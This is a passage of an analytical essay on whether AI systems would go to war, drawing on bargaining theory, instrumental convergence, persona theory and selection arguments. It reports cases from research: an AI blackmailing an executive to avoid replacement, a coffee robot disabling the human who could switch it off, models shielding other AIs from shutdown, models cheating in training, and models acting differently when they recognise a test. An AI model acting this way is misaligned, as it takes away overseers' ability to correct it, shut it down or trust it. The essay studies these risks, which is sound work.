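If all three premises are true, some causes of human war would be absent from conflicts between AI systems, but others would remain.

| Possible cause of war | Would AI systems still have it? |
|---|---|
| Pleasure in attacking, revenge or hate | No, since nothing would make another side's losses valuable in themselves |
| Status for fighters | No, since they would not want rank or the mates and wealth it brings |
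| An inherited enemy | No, unless people named one |
| Overconfidence from seeing a large crowd | No, since they would have no instincts suited to fights between small bands |
| Ordinary mistakes about who would win | Yes |
| Secrets about strength, and promises that nobody can enforce | Yes |
| Wanting something the other side holds | Yes, if it helps with a task |
| Orders from people | Yes |

The first four are real gains. In the running example from Fearon's model, machines that neither enjoyed fighting nor cared about being ahead could settle anywhere in the full bargaining range of 0.5–0.7.

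But fear of death is an evolved drive too, and it helps keep the peace by making war worse for those who fight. Suppose A is an AI system that minds its own destruction so little that it values the harm from war at only 0.02 of the prize instead of 0.1. It now insists on at least 0.58, and the range of deals both sides would accept shrinks to 0.58–0.7. If B underrates A's chance of winning by more than 0.12, no deal is possible; before, the limit was 0.2. The effect would be smaller if A also cared less about the prize. Still, an AI system that didn't evolve by natural selection may lack some of the reluctance to fight as well as the taste for war, and optimists usually consider only the missing taste for war.

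### Fighting without a drive to dominate

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the public argument that Zador and LeCun's article set off with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. However small the risk of being switched off, the best policy for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, and the robot needs no hatred or survival instinct to press it.

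For example, suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human has a 1 percent chance of switching the robot off. The robot can expect 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. LeCun answered that designers would add safeguards to the objective, as car makers add brakes. A penalty of 0.02 for pressing the button would be enough here, but not if the chance of being switched off were 10 percent, since pressing would then gain 0.1. Zador objected that attacking people is risky. If pressing the button carried a 5 percent chance that other people would stop the robot, it could expect only 0.95 from pressing, compared with 0.99 in the first case for not pressing, and should leave the human alone.

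Both answers are reasonable, but neither relies on the absence of natural selection. Zador relies on deterrence, which also works on people. LeCun relies on designers choosing the right penalties, and he and Russell disagreed about how well designers do this. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks when it saw the harm. Russell thought this supported his side, because Facebook had started with the wrong objective. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

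The same confusion arises about survival. Hinton said of a chatbot that had faced shutdown in a test, "They want to survive like we do." When Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) asked whether the chatbot had a survival instinct, he instead cited the ability of intelligent agents to create subgoals. That is an instrumental reason to survive, and Zador and LeCun's point about evolution doesn't rule it out.

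Even the optimists expect some machines to fight, though those defending against dangerous machines would not need a will to dominate. Zador proposed well-armed "protector robots" to stop other robots from killing people. LeCun wanted specialized machines, which he compared to police, to neutralize dangerous ones. Boudry thinks docile AI systems will have to hunt down feral ones.

### What would count against the premises

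The first premise depends on the evidence that war has evolved roots. Evidence that ordinary people readily attack outsiders wherever they learn the custom of war, but rarely elsewhere, would weaken the premise.

Boudry and Pinker both accept that machines competing and reproducing without human supervision could become ruthless, and Boudry would ban the release of AI systems that copy themselves. On his account, AI systems would no longer be domesticated if they were spreading because of what they did, and not because people chose to copy them.

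The third premise looks the most vulnerable. In his debate with LeCun, Brown compared the training of language models to evolution, since in both a simple rule applied on a huge scale can produce complex results. Studies of the models' internal workings suggest they have developed pathways for doing mathematics that nobody programmed. Training can therefore build complicated mechanisms without anyone designing them, which *Irrational AI-nxiety* took to be unlikely. This doesn't show that training builds aggressive mechanisms. Mathematical ability helps a model predict text and earn high scores, and a habit of attacking would have to help in some similar way for training to produce it.

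Incidents are hard to interpret as evidence for such a habit. In one test, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was given the role of an email agent at a fictional company and threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he cancelled plans to replace it. Boudry considers this role-play, because every detail of the scenario pointed towards blackmail. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) similarly blames the year's hacking incidents on people who encouraged the systems' behaviour and then stopped watching. Even if these explanations are right, the systems could still do serious harm. Boudry recognizes this and advises against giving today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

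A better test would offer a model a peaceful option that served its task better than attacking, in a setting with no hint of villains or revenge. The model would then have no instrumental reason to attack. If models still attacked across many differently worded versions, accepting a worse result in order to harm the other side, that would look like spite. It would be strong evidence that training had produced a preference for conflict without natural selection and without anyone intending it.

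## The reply that conflict needs no drive to fight

Russell's coffee robot disables the human only because doing so makes the robot more likely to fetch the coffee. Many other goals would give a robot a similar reason. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with harmless goals can therefore do harm unless people design them carefully.

In a later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he describes a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. Like the coffee robot, it has a reason to stop anyone who might switch it off, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid killing that person. It also has a reason to rob banks, because money would buy chess books and tutors. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) adds that a system that can play more chess by copying itself should try to make copies.

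Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds the word misleading. He points out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. The difference matters for war because someone who enjoys dominating others gets something from it even when it serves no other purpose. An agent that attacks for instrumental reasons should stop as soon as it finds an easier way to reach its goal.

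Bostrom argues that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on its final goals, the goals it pursues for their own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. Pinker and LeCun say much the same when they deny that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. Bostrom also argues that some things help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis, and his examples are survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Freedom from interference also helps with many final goals, and one way to get it is to control whoever might interfere.

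So even if LeCun is right that machines have no inborn wish to dominate, some of them might still seek control if the drive to submit that he wants to build into them fails.

### Whether AI systems have the goals this requires

The argument applies to agents whose goals extend some way into the future. Optimists reply that existing systems have no such goals. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argued that a chess program has no goals at all, because the goal of winning belongs to the people who choose the game and the method of searching for moves.

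This was a reasonable description of chess programs. Tarsney (2025) agrees in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that language models aren't particularly agentic on their own. But an AI agent built from such a model takes an objective from a person and revises its plan as results come in. Even if the objective belongs to the person, the agent still has instrumental reasons to remove obstacles to it.

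An agent's reasons depend on how long its objective lasts. An agent with one afternoon's work has a reason to avoid interruption that afternoon, but no reason to accumulate money or computers that would only be useful next year. The optimists' reply therefore works better against the idea of a long, secret campaign for power than against that of a single attack.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes a different objection, which applies even to agents with lasting goals. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. We can't infer that an agent will pursue power however much that harms others just because power is useful to it. An agent that pursues some power may stop far short of disempowering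 humanity.

Training can produce goals that nobody intended. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts such examples but points out that many involve very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, a language model, what it would do if it were superintelligent and its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It rejected his suggestion of giving everyone tumours to speed up the research and gave moral reasons.

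This is weak evidence about behaviour, since a model can describe the right action and then take another. But it shows that a language model can recognize limits that nobody has spelled out, which Omohundro's chess robot could not. Thorstad is also arguing against the claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity. Two groups of agents could fight over a data centre without either wanting to do that.

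### Attempts to prove it

Some researchers have tried to make the argument mathematical. In the best-known attempt, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues compared actions by how many future states they leave within reach. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or carry on, which lets it choose between two others. If the agent is equally likely to value any of the three states most, carrying on is best in two cases out of three. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, across the possible ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among states, keeping more options open is best at least as often as keeping fewer.

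Thorstad answers with a thought experiment in which we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same method of counting, most agents would enter Dreamland. Either this is an easy way to make AI safe, or the number of states an action leads to is a poor guide to what an agent will do. The second seems more likely, and it undermines the original theorem as a prediction about shutdown.

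Tarsney uses a more general model, in which an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one option allows everything another allows and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take it. Survival fits this description fairly well, because a surviving agent can usually produce the same result as its destruction would have by doing nothing.

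However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of such options in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will choose. For example, suppose an agent has two options and there are four outcomes. The first option lets it rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

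| Agent's goals | Value of ruling one outcome out | Value of making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to satisfy takes the first option, and one that is hard to satisfy takes the second. If we don't know which kind we have built, we can't predict its choice from the fact that power is useful.

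Tarsney thinks the instrumental argument is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would be attractive given almost any goal, than in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky. Bostrom likewise warned that competition between agents of similar strength complicates his thesis in ways that nobody fully understands. Fights between AI coalitions would happen in a world of rivals, so although the argument gives a reason to expect that AI systems will sometimes want what others have, we can't use it to predict how often they will fight for it.

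### Three ways to miss a peaceful deal

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Jesse Clifton considers why highly capable AI systems would fight when another outcome would be better for all of them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities.) The essay is part of a 2022 series he wrote with Martin and DiGiovanni. Apart from some implausible cases, he attributes such conflict between rational agents to three causes: private information that they have reason not to disclose, inability to commit to a peaceful settlement, and miscoordination.

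The first two are Fearon's. Miscoordination can happen even without them, when each side binds itself to a demand because it expects the other to give way. In Fearon's example, where any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 avoids war, A might commit to fight if it gets less than 0.65, while B commits to fight rather than concede more than 0.55. Either demand alone is compatible with peace, but together they cause a war.

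AI systems might be better than people at solving the first two problems. They could let a rival inspect copies of them, or they could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton gives several reasons for doubt. AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can do either. Designing a more transparent successor also takes time, during which a rival could get ahead. And two sides that can make firm commitments could still make incompatible ones, and the ability could even encourage them to threaten each other more.

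Clifton separately considers conflict-prone preferences, which shrink the range of outcomes an agent prefers to conflict. An extreme example is pure spite, in which an agent acts as though its goal were to make another agent do as badly as possible. Another is unforgivingness, in which an agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement but its favourite. Clifton thinks such extremes are unlikely. Milder spite, or a taste for risk, matters more because it makes the other causes of war worse.

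Suppose that A is mildly spiteful and values every unit B goes without at half a unit of its own. Without spite, A would find a share of 0.5 as good as war. But that share would leave B with 0.5, while war would leave B with only 0.3, so the spiteful A prefers to fight. B now has to concede about 0.57 to keep the peace. A deal is still possible if B knows how strong A is, but spite leaves less room for error. Without it, B could underrate A's chance of winning by up to 0.2 before a deal became impossible, and with it the limit is about 0.13. An error of 0.15 therefore leads to war, although neither the error nor the spite would have caused one alone.

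The optimists are therefore right that it matters whether AI systems have such preferences. Clifton suggests that AI systems could acquire them without natural selection, for instance through training that rewards agents for outperforming rivals.

### Goldstein's case for war between AI and humanity

Goldstein argues that people and AI systems would be especially likely to fight, and his argument doesn't rely on AI being aggressive. It covers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as people. He thinks bargaining would no longer be a useful way to understand the conflict if the AI systems were vastly stronger. The AI systems wouldn't need a government of their own, since they could fight as a swarm of identical agents or as one side in a civil war.

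He expects information failures partly because AI abilities are hard to measure. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. There would be no earlier wars between people and AI to learn from, and biological weapons might not harm a machine. AI systems also behave unpredictably in new situations.

Uncertainty doesn't by itself cause war, since both sides could be equally unsure. Goldstein thinks the two sides would disagree, because they may analyse evidence differently and because many people would assume that AI could only be docile. Humans would be making that last mistake, so it could cause a war even if the AI systems weren't prone to overconfidence.

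Changes in power are the other main problem. AI systems improve, sometimes suddenly, as developers use more data and computation, and they may increasingly improve themselves. Suppose people and AI systems compete for a prize of size 1 this year and another next year. A war destroys a fifth of each prize, and the winner takes the rest. People would have a 95 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 5 percent chance next year.

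If people attack now, they can expect 1.52. If they wait, the AI systems could expect 0.76 from fighting next year, so people can't count on more than 0.24 of next year's prize. Even if the AI systems gave up all of this year's prize, people would get only 1.24 by waiting, so they do better to attack. The AI systems would gladly promise a larger share next year, but they would have no reason to keep the promise.

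In this example people start the war, and the AI systems would much rather avoid it. The war depends on a large shift in power. If people's chance of winning fell only from 70 percent to 30 percent, attacking would be worth 1.12 and waiting could be worth up to 1.44, so a deal would be possible. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in ability are the most dangerous for this reason, and he proposes limits on how fast AI improves. He also points out that some concessions would change the balance of power. If AI systems accept an off-switch, for example, they become weaker in every later dispute.

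Goldstein's conclusion depends on AI systems becoming comparable to states while their goals still conflict with ours, and he doesn't estimate how likely that is. But if it happens, a lack of aggressive drives in those systems would do little to solve either problem.

### Restraints that might be missing too

Human psychology and culture also give people reasons not to fight, or to stop. Goldstein discusses one example, the focal points that help enemies limit a war. A focal point is an obvious stopping place, such as a river, a border or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, that each side expects the other to respect.

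In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks its enemy is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. Human enemies can often be that confident because each has civilians and cities the other could attack in return. AI systems may have neither, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

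The same could be true of other restraints, although this is an inference from what we know about people, not a finding about AI systems. The most important may be fear of death. Tooby and Cosmides expected attackers to panic and run once they looked certain to die, because the dead get no share of the gains. Defenders can therefore sometimes win by making the attackers' deaths look certain.

The argument from self-preservation may not apply to an agent that can be copied. Bostrom argues that software that can copy itself exactly need not value any particular copy much, as long as something continues to pursue its goal. Omohundro agrees that losing one copy of many is less of a disaster, but he still expects copies to protect themselves, because each can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

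Suppose an attack needs ten copies, all of which will be destroyed, and replacing each one takes resources worth 1% of the prize. The attack is worthwhile if it raises the chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. None of the ten men in the risk contract would join an attack that was certain to kill him. Copies that share a goal would also have less reason to shirk, since success would serve that goal whichever of them received the spoils. They could therefore avoid the problem that Tooby and Cosmides thought made coalitional aggression so rare among animals.

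All this depends on the copies' goals. If each copy's only goal is to finish its own task, the others' success does not advance that goal, and the copy has as much reason to withdraw as a man does. Copies of the same model can also work for rival owners. Even if copies share a goal, an enemy could still deter them by threatening that goal or the computers they all depend on.

AI systems could also lack a reluctance to kill. Omohundro's chess robot has none because nobody designed it to have any. GPT-4o's answer to Thorstad suggests that training can provide something similar, but an army might prefer a system without it.

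People also have ties to other groups. Mobile foragers often have relatives in neighbouring bands, and in the villages Chagnon studied, nobody tried to make men attack places where they had close kin. AI systems have no kin, though copies of one model on opposing sides might find it easier to understand and verify each other. An AI system might have no friends on the other side, but it might also have no inherited enemies there, because an artificial mind, as Bostrom points out, need not have any in-group loyalty.

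### Whether the missing drives make war less likely

In Fearon's example, an AI system that barely minds its own destruction demands at least 0.58 of the prize. A human side that fears death demands 0.5 if it doesn't enjoy fighting, and 0.65 if its enjoyment is worth 0.15 of the prize. The AI system is therefore more peaceful than the human side only if the human enjoyment is worth more than 0.08, which is the value of the losses that people mind and the AI system doesn't.

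Evolved drives can both push humans into conflict and restrain them from it. Nobody knows which effect is usually larger, and the answer probably varies from one human group to another. A machine with neither anger nor fear may well be less dangerous than a gang leader who wants to avenge his brother, but it may be more dangerous than a government whose voters dread casualties. The absence of evolved drives is therefore a good reason to expect AI systems to fight less over revenge, honour or rank, and to stop fighting when it no longer serves their goals. But it gives little reason to expect fewer conflicts overall unless people also find ways to verify what AI systems can do, enforce agreements with them, and replace the restraints that fear and kinship provide among humans.

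## The argument that AI systems inherit the drives from human text

Natural selection shaped the people who wrote the text that language models learn to predict. If learning to predict people passes on their drives, a model could acquire a taste for dominance or revenge without having evolved. It could also acquire some human restraints, such as fear of death. This argument challenges a view shared by optimists and many of their critics, that AI systems lack the drives natural selection gave people.

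### From predicting people to acting like one

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain how a model could come to behave like a person. In one of their examples, a model that has only been pretrained completes a story about Linda, who asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a model has to represent what each character wants and knows. Similarly, to continue a war memoir, it has to represent which side a soldier is on, whom he blames and whether his side outnumbers the enemy, because what he says next depends on these things.

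Pretraining penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that stories about a burned barn continue with revenge 70 percent of the time and with a truce 30 percent of the time. A model that predicts these proportions has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives a truce a 90 percent chance has an average penalty of 1.64. A model is therefore penalized more if it predicts that people will be more peaceful than they are in the text.

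After pretraining, the model can imitate many characters, or personas, including partisans and soldiers but also judges, nurses and fictional robots. In post-training, developers reward the responses they want from one character, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. Marks and colleagues think this training mostly refines a character the model could already imitate. When developers connect the model to tools, the resulting agent acts roughly as the model predicts the Assistant would act.

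On this account, each training example is also evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. Suppose a model gives a 90 percent probability to a conscientious Assistant and 10 percent to a malicious one. A conscientious programmer would slip a security hole into someone's code 1 percent of the time, and a malicious one 50 percent of the time. If developers reward one response containing such a hole, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a malicious Assistant to about 85 percent. But if the user had asked for insecure code, for a security class, say, both characters would probably have written it, and the probability would stay near 10 percent. Real training is messier, and Marks and colleagues think a strict version of the Bayesian view is too strong.

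Some odd behaviour fits their account. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it said that "our ancestors" needed quick energy, although it has no ancestors. Another Claude model, running a vending machine, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer. These slips show that the Assistant draws on human characters, but a model can talk like a person without having human drives.

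### What Bengio and Amodei expect

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argued that AI systems could acquire dangerous goals mainly through reinforcement learning or by imitating people. They said that even a system with ordinary human moral flaws could be dangerous, because many copies could run in parallel and communicate faster than people do. At that time they still considered instrumental reasons the main source of self-preservation. In *Introducing LawZero*, which announced his non-profit research organisation, Bengio asked whether it was still wise to imitate people along with their "cognitive biases, moral weaknesses" and potential for deception.

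Bengio has since told a World Economic Forum podcast that evolution made people want to survive, and that models that learn to imitate us "acquire a lot of human drives". He gave the instrumental explanation as well. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, he offered evidence that he thinks favours imitation. In some experiments, AI systems disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from being shut down. Bengio doesn't see how this helps the system that does it, whereas protecting others like oneself is very human.

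Another possible explanation is that copies that share a goal have an instrumental reason to keep one another running. A model could also have learned from human writing that it is wrong to destroy anything that might mind, whatever group it belongs to. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same opportunity to protect a person, an animal or an ordinary program. If it took risks only for other AI systems, that would look like in-group favouritism, though it would not show hostility to an out-group.

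An inherited wish to survive could make some conflicts less likely and others more so. In the running example from Fearon's model, an AI system that minds its own destruction as much as people do would accept 0.5 of the prize, instead of insisting on 0.58. But it would also have a new reason to fight, because developers shut down old models to replace them.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that training must lead AI systems to seek power as a means to their goals. In his experience, models don't pursue one narrow goal. He writes that they "inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining, and post-training is thought to select among them. But he adds that a model could have a power-hungry persona, as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying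 to achieve. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, such a character would want power even when it served no other goal. In Fearon's model, this desire would narrow the bargaining range just as enjoyment of fighting does.

Amodei also worries about science fiction in which machines rebel. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a reply for Claude Opus 4, with words about hiding a secret goal. The model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a standard example from stories and essays about AI takeover. Its post-training probably didn't encourage that goal. Many novels already present humanity as the machines' enemy, so an AI system could inherit that enemy even if optimists are right that it will have none unless people name one.

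If the persona account is right, dangerous behaviour should have familiar causes. Marks and colleagues mention ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment. They suggest that a model might represent the Assistant as believing that people have mistreated it and therefore wanting revenge on its developer. A rival AI system might not provide much protection because, as Amodei points out, companies use similar training methods and may build on a small number of base models, so the same flaw could appear in many systems at once.

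### Copying a person's mistakes

An AI system could also pick up human aggression from the person it works for. Developers often train systems to infer what people want from their choices. Clifton warns that such a system may not correct for biases that lead people into more conflict than they would endorse.

Suppose A, in the running example, is a person who refuses any share below 0.65 when angry but would accept 0.5 once calm. An AI negotiator that learns from his angry refusals will insist on 0.65, which leaves only the range 0.65–0.7. The negotiator can be trying to do exactly what A wants and be mistaken about what that is, without being angry or even imitating an angry character.

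More data may not reveal the mistake, since A might also have refused an offer of 0.6 because he thought B was bluffing. Clifton notes that inferring preferences is especially hard with several parties, because the system must also infer what each person believed about the others.

### Knowledge, readiness and motive

The claim that a model has inherited tribal behaviour could mean that it has learned how partisans behave, that it tends to behave like one when the context suggests it, or that it has a motive that persists across contexts. A capable language model has almost certainly learned how partisans behave, so the dispute is about the other two meanings.

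Tajfel's experiment with the Bristol schoolboys suggests how to tell them apart. A model could choose between giving its own group 19 points and the other group 25, or giving them 7 and 1. Researchers could first ask it to predict what a villager in a feud would choose. They could then have it choose for its own side in a story about a feud, and again in a dry budgeting task with the same payoffs. Idealized results would look like this:

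| What the model has inherited | Prediction for the villager | Its own choice in the feud story | Its own choice in the budgeting task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge only | 7 and 1 | 19 and 25 | 19 and 25 |
| Knowledge and readiness | 7 and 1 | 7 and 1 | 19 and 25 |
| A persistent motive | 7 and 1 | 7 and 1 | 7 and 1 |

The test would need precautions. The model might choose 7 and 1 for instrumental reasons if a weaker rival would be useful to it later. It might also behave well because it recognized a test. And a persistent motive needn't produce an attack every time, since people and chimpanzees are also more willing to attack when the odds are good. Researchers would therefore have to vary the wording while keeping the situation the same, because a motive should persist across wordings, while a performance may not.

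A readiness to act out human aggression could be dangerous even without the drive behind it. AI agents in a real dispute will usually have messages in front of them about threats, rivals and broken promises, which are the cues needed to prompt that behavior.

### Whether models store hostile traits

Several recent studies summarized by Marks and colleagues suggest that some hostile traits appear across more than one kind of prompt. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, which has no obvious connection to the code. When researchers changed the training prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, training no longer produced this broader hostility, as the Bayesian example would predict.

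Amodei describes a similar result from Anthropic's real training environments. Researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, and then behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a "bad person". The problem went away when Anthropic changed the instructions to invite cheating and to say that this would help the researchers understand the environments.

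Wang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that behaved harmfully after narrow training and found an internal feature that strongly controlled this behaviour. Strengthening the feature increased the harmful behaviour, and weakening it reduced it. The feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Chen and colleagues (2025) found patterns of activity for several traits, including evil, and broke the pattern for evil down into components such as psychological manipulation and insults. Narrow training therefore seems to bring out a kind of character the model had already learned.

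This is good evidence that models can store malice as a general trait. But coalitional aggression also requires loyalty, and a malicious character might treat its own side as badly as the other. Marks and colleagues add that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those learned later. If so, human-like features would be overrepresented among those researchers find.

In one of their own experiments, the researchers tested whether a preference persists when the model isn't speaking as the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether the model will calculate the odds of rolling a seven with two dice (heads) or write a program to poison a city's water supply (tails). The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent.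 Across 50 versions with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, the model generally favoured the result that led to its preferred task. Before post-training, the same model had typically given each result a probability of about 50 percent.

The preference therefore affects more than the Assistant's own lines, which makes it more like a persistent motive than a performance. But post-training must have produced it, since the earlier model didn't show it. The experiment is better evidence that developers can give a model lasting preferences, good or bad, than that human text alone produces them.

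### Peaceful text and later training

Human writing also contains treaties, laws and condemnations of war. The persona account allows for this, since it holds that a model learns peaceful characters along with violent ones. Marks and colleagues want developers to add more stories about AI systems that behave admirably. They cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that increasing the share of pretraining text that described AI behaving badly produced a worse-behaved assistant, while more descriptions of good behaviour produced a better one. The balance of the text matters, but a model predicts from context. If it gives revenge a 70 percent chance in stories about burned barns, adding a million cookbooks to its training text would not change that figure.

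Post-training might suppress any violent tendencies that a model picks up from human text. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document that describes the character Claude should have, and Amodei thinks it is feasible in 2026 to train a model that almost never violates the document's spirit. Bengio calls such efforts a game of cat and mouse, because the most advanced models can tell when someone is testing them and behave differently. Amodei also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of Anthropic's tests, and that a test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal activity to make it believe the situation was real.

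Marks and colleagues suggest that if developers train an assistant to deny that it deserves moral consideration, the model may infer that the Assistant is lying under pressure and represent it as resentful.

Longer post-training could unintentionally weaken the drives that AI systems inherit from human text. In its short statement on the *persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that the account explains an important part of how assistants behave today, but less sure that it is complete or will remain accurate. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without human examples, as it has in chess and Go. A system that got its goals this way might be dangerous, but not because it resembled a soldier or a partisan. However, Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that the account became less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training.

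Bengio admits that nobody can guarantee that the companies' methods will fail, but he finds even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe unacceptable. He proposes a different kind of training, called Scientist AI, in which the system would learn to explain why people say things rather than to imitate them. If its data included a speech calling the neighbours thieves, it would record that somebody made the claim, and separately estimate whether the claim was true and why the speaker made it. Such a system should have knowledge of tribal behaviour without the readiness or motive to engage in it.

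Nobody has built one at full scale, and Wiblin's summary mentions critics who doubt it would work so well in practice or arrive in time. LawZero plans to train small models this way and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. If the ordinary models protected one another or resisted shutdown more often, that would be evidence that imitation partly causes this behavior.

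### A drive with nothing to serve

Human aggression is tied to hormones, kin and reproduction, and a language model has none of these. Boudry makes a similar objection about deception. Deceiving others helps an animal survive or reproduce, but once a model is deployed, its future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. He concludes that models only appear to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares its undying love only appears to be in love. One could likewise say that an AI system that talks like a warrior only appears aggressive.

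The objection shows that the model has no evolutionary reason to be aggressive, but a motive can outlast the reason that produced it. People still like sugar where food is plentiful. Boudry accepts that even the appearance of deception can be worrying. In a reply he quotes, the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, argues that people in AI companies talk about models' motivations because doing so is useful and predictive. By that standard, a model that reliably attacked weaker rivals would have something that works like the drive, whatever it felt.

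Boudry is more convincing about persistence. Unlike a hungry person, who will look for food unprompted, a model does nothing until it receives input. A copied drive may therefore fade unless something in the context sustains it. An agent's own earlier messages could sustain it over days of work. Marks and colleagues describe a small version of this effect, in which a model that begins its reply by agreeing to a harmful request tends to comply. Similarly, an agent that has written that another group cheated it may then act as a cheated person would.

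## The argument that competition would produce the drives again

A model might learn no taste for fighting from human text, or post-training might remove whatever it did learn. Competition among AI systems could still produce such a taste later. Evolution by natural selection doesn't require genes or bodies. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions:

- individuals differ from one another (variation);
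- new individuals resemble the ones they came from (retention);
- some kinds leave more copies than others (differential fitness).

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses web browsers as an example of natural selection. Browsers had different features, each version built on the last, and users moved to the ones that worked better, so selection occurred even though browsers have no desires. Internet Explorer kept failing on newer websites and died out, while Chrome did so well that its rivals now imitate it.

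Even a small advantage can make a trait common. Suppose 1 percent of AI agents cut corners in ways that most people would object to, and this makes them useful enough that people copy them 10 percent more often than the others. After about 48 generations, they make up half of all agents. This would take 1,200 years with human generations of 25 years, but less than a year if a new version of each agent came out every week.

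### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI development will easily meet all three conditions. Companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and imitate whatever succeeds. His example of an agent that cuts corners is one instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" rather than "never break the law". It can do everything the law-abiding agent can and has extra options, so it will tend to do better, and companies that refuse to use such agents may lose business to companies that do. He also expects companies to check their agents less and less, because checking takes time and rivals may skip it.

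Hendrycks then asks whether the processes that made some animals cooperative would also protect people from AI. One is reciprocity, or helping those who can return the favour, but he thinks it would stop working once people had nothing useful to offer. Another is kin selection, which favours helping relatives because they carry many of the same genes. He points out that we are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and we wouldn't want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows. The third is selection between groups, which he says promotes "in-group benevolence, but inter-group viciousness". A group made up only of AI systems would outcompete one that included people, unless the people contributed something. He therefore expects AI systems to cooperate with one another and compete with us.

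This is close to a prediction of coalitional aggression, with all AI systems on one side. But Hendrycks also warns of perpetual conflict between AI systems. His account allows both outcomes because they depend on how similar the systems are. Selection favours systems that help others carrying the same information, and often favours competing with those that don't. Copies of one model might therefore support each other and treat another company's model as an outsider, just as they would a person.

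Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, for any behaviour that helps a system's information spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves people without jobs is selfish in this sense, and so is a chatbot so charming that its users would protest if the company switched it off. Selection could produce much selfishness of this kind without producing any fighting. He notes that hoarding power can make an agent less likely to spread. An agent that attacks others also gives them a reason to destroy it, so selection favours attacks only where they usually succeed and go unpunished.

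### Hinton on competing machines

Geoffrey Hinton has made a related argument in public talks, including one in New York in May 2026 that Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*. Hinton traced human tribalism, including a willingness to be "extremely nasty to the other tribe", to millions of years of competition between warring bands of chimps. He expects the race between companies to build the most capable AI to lead to "things that aren't nice beings towards us".

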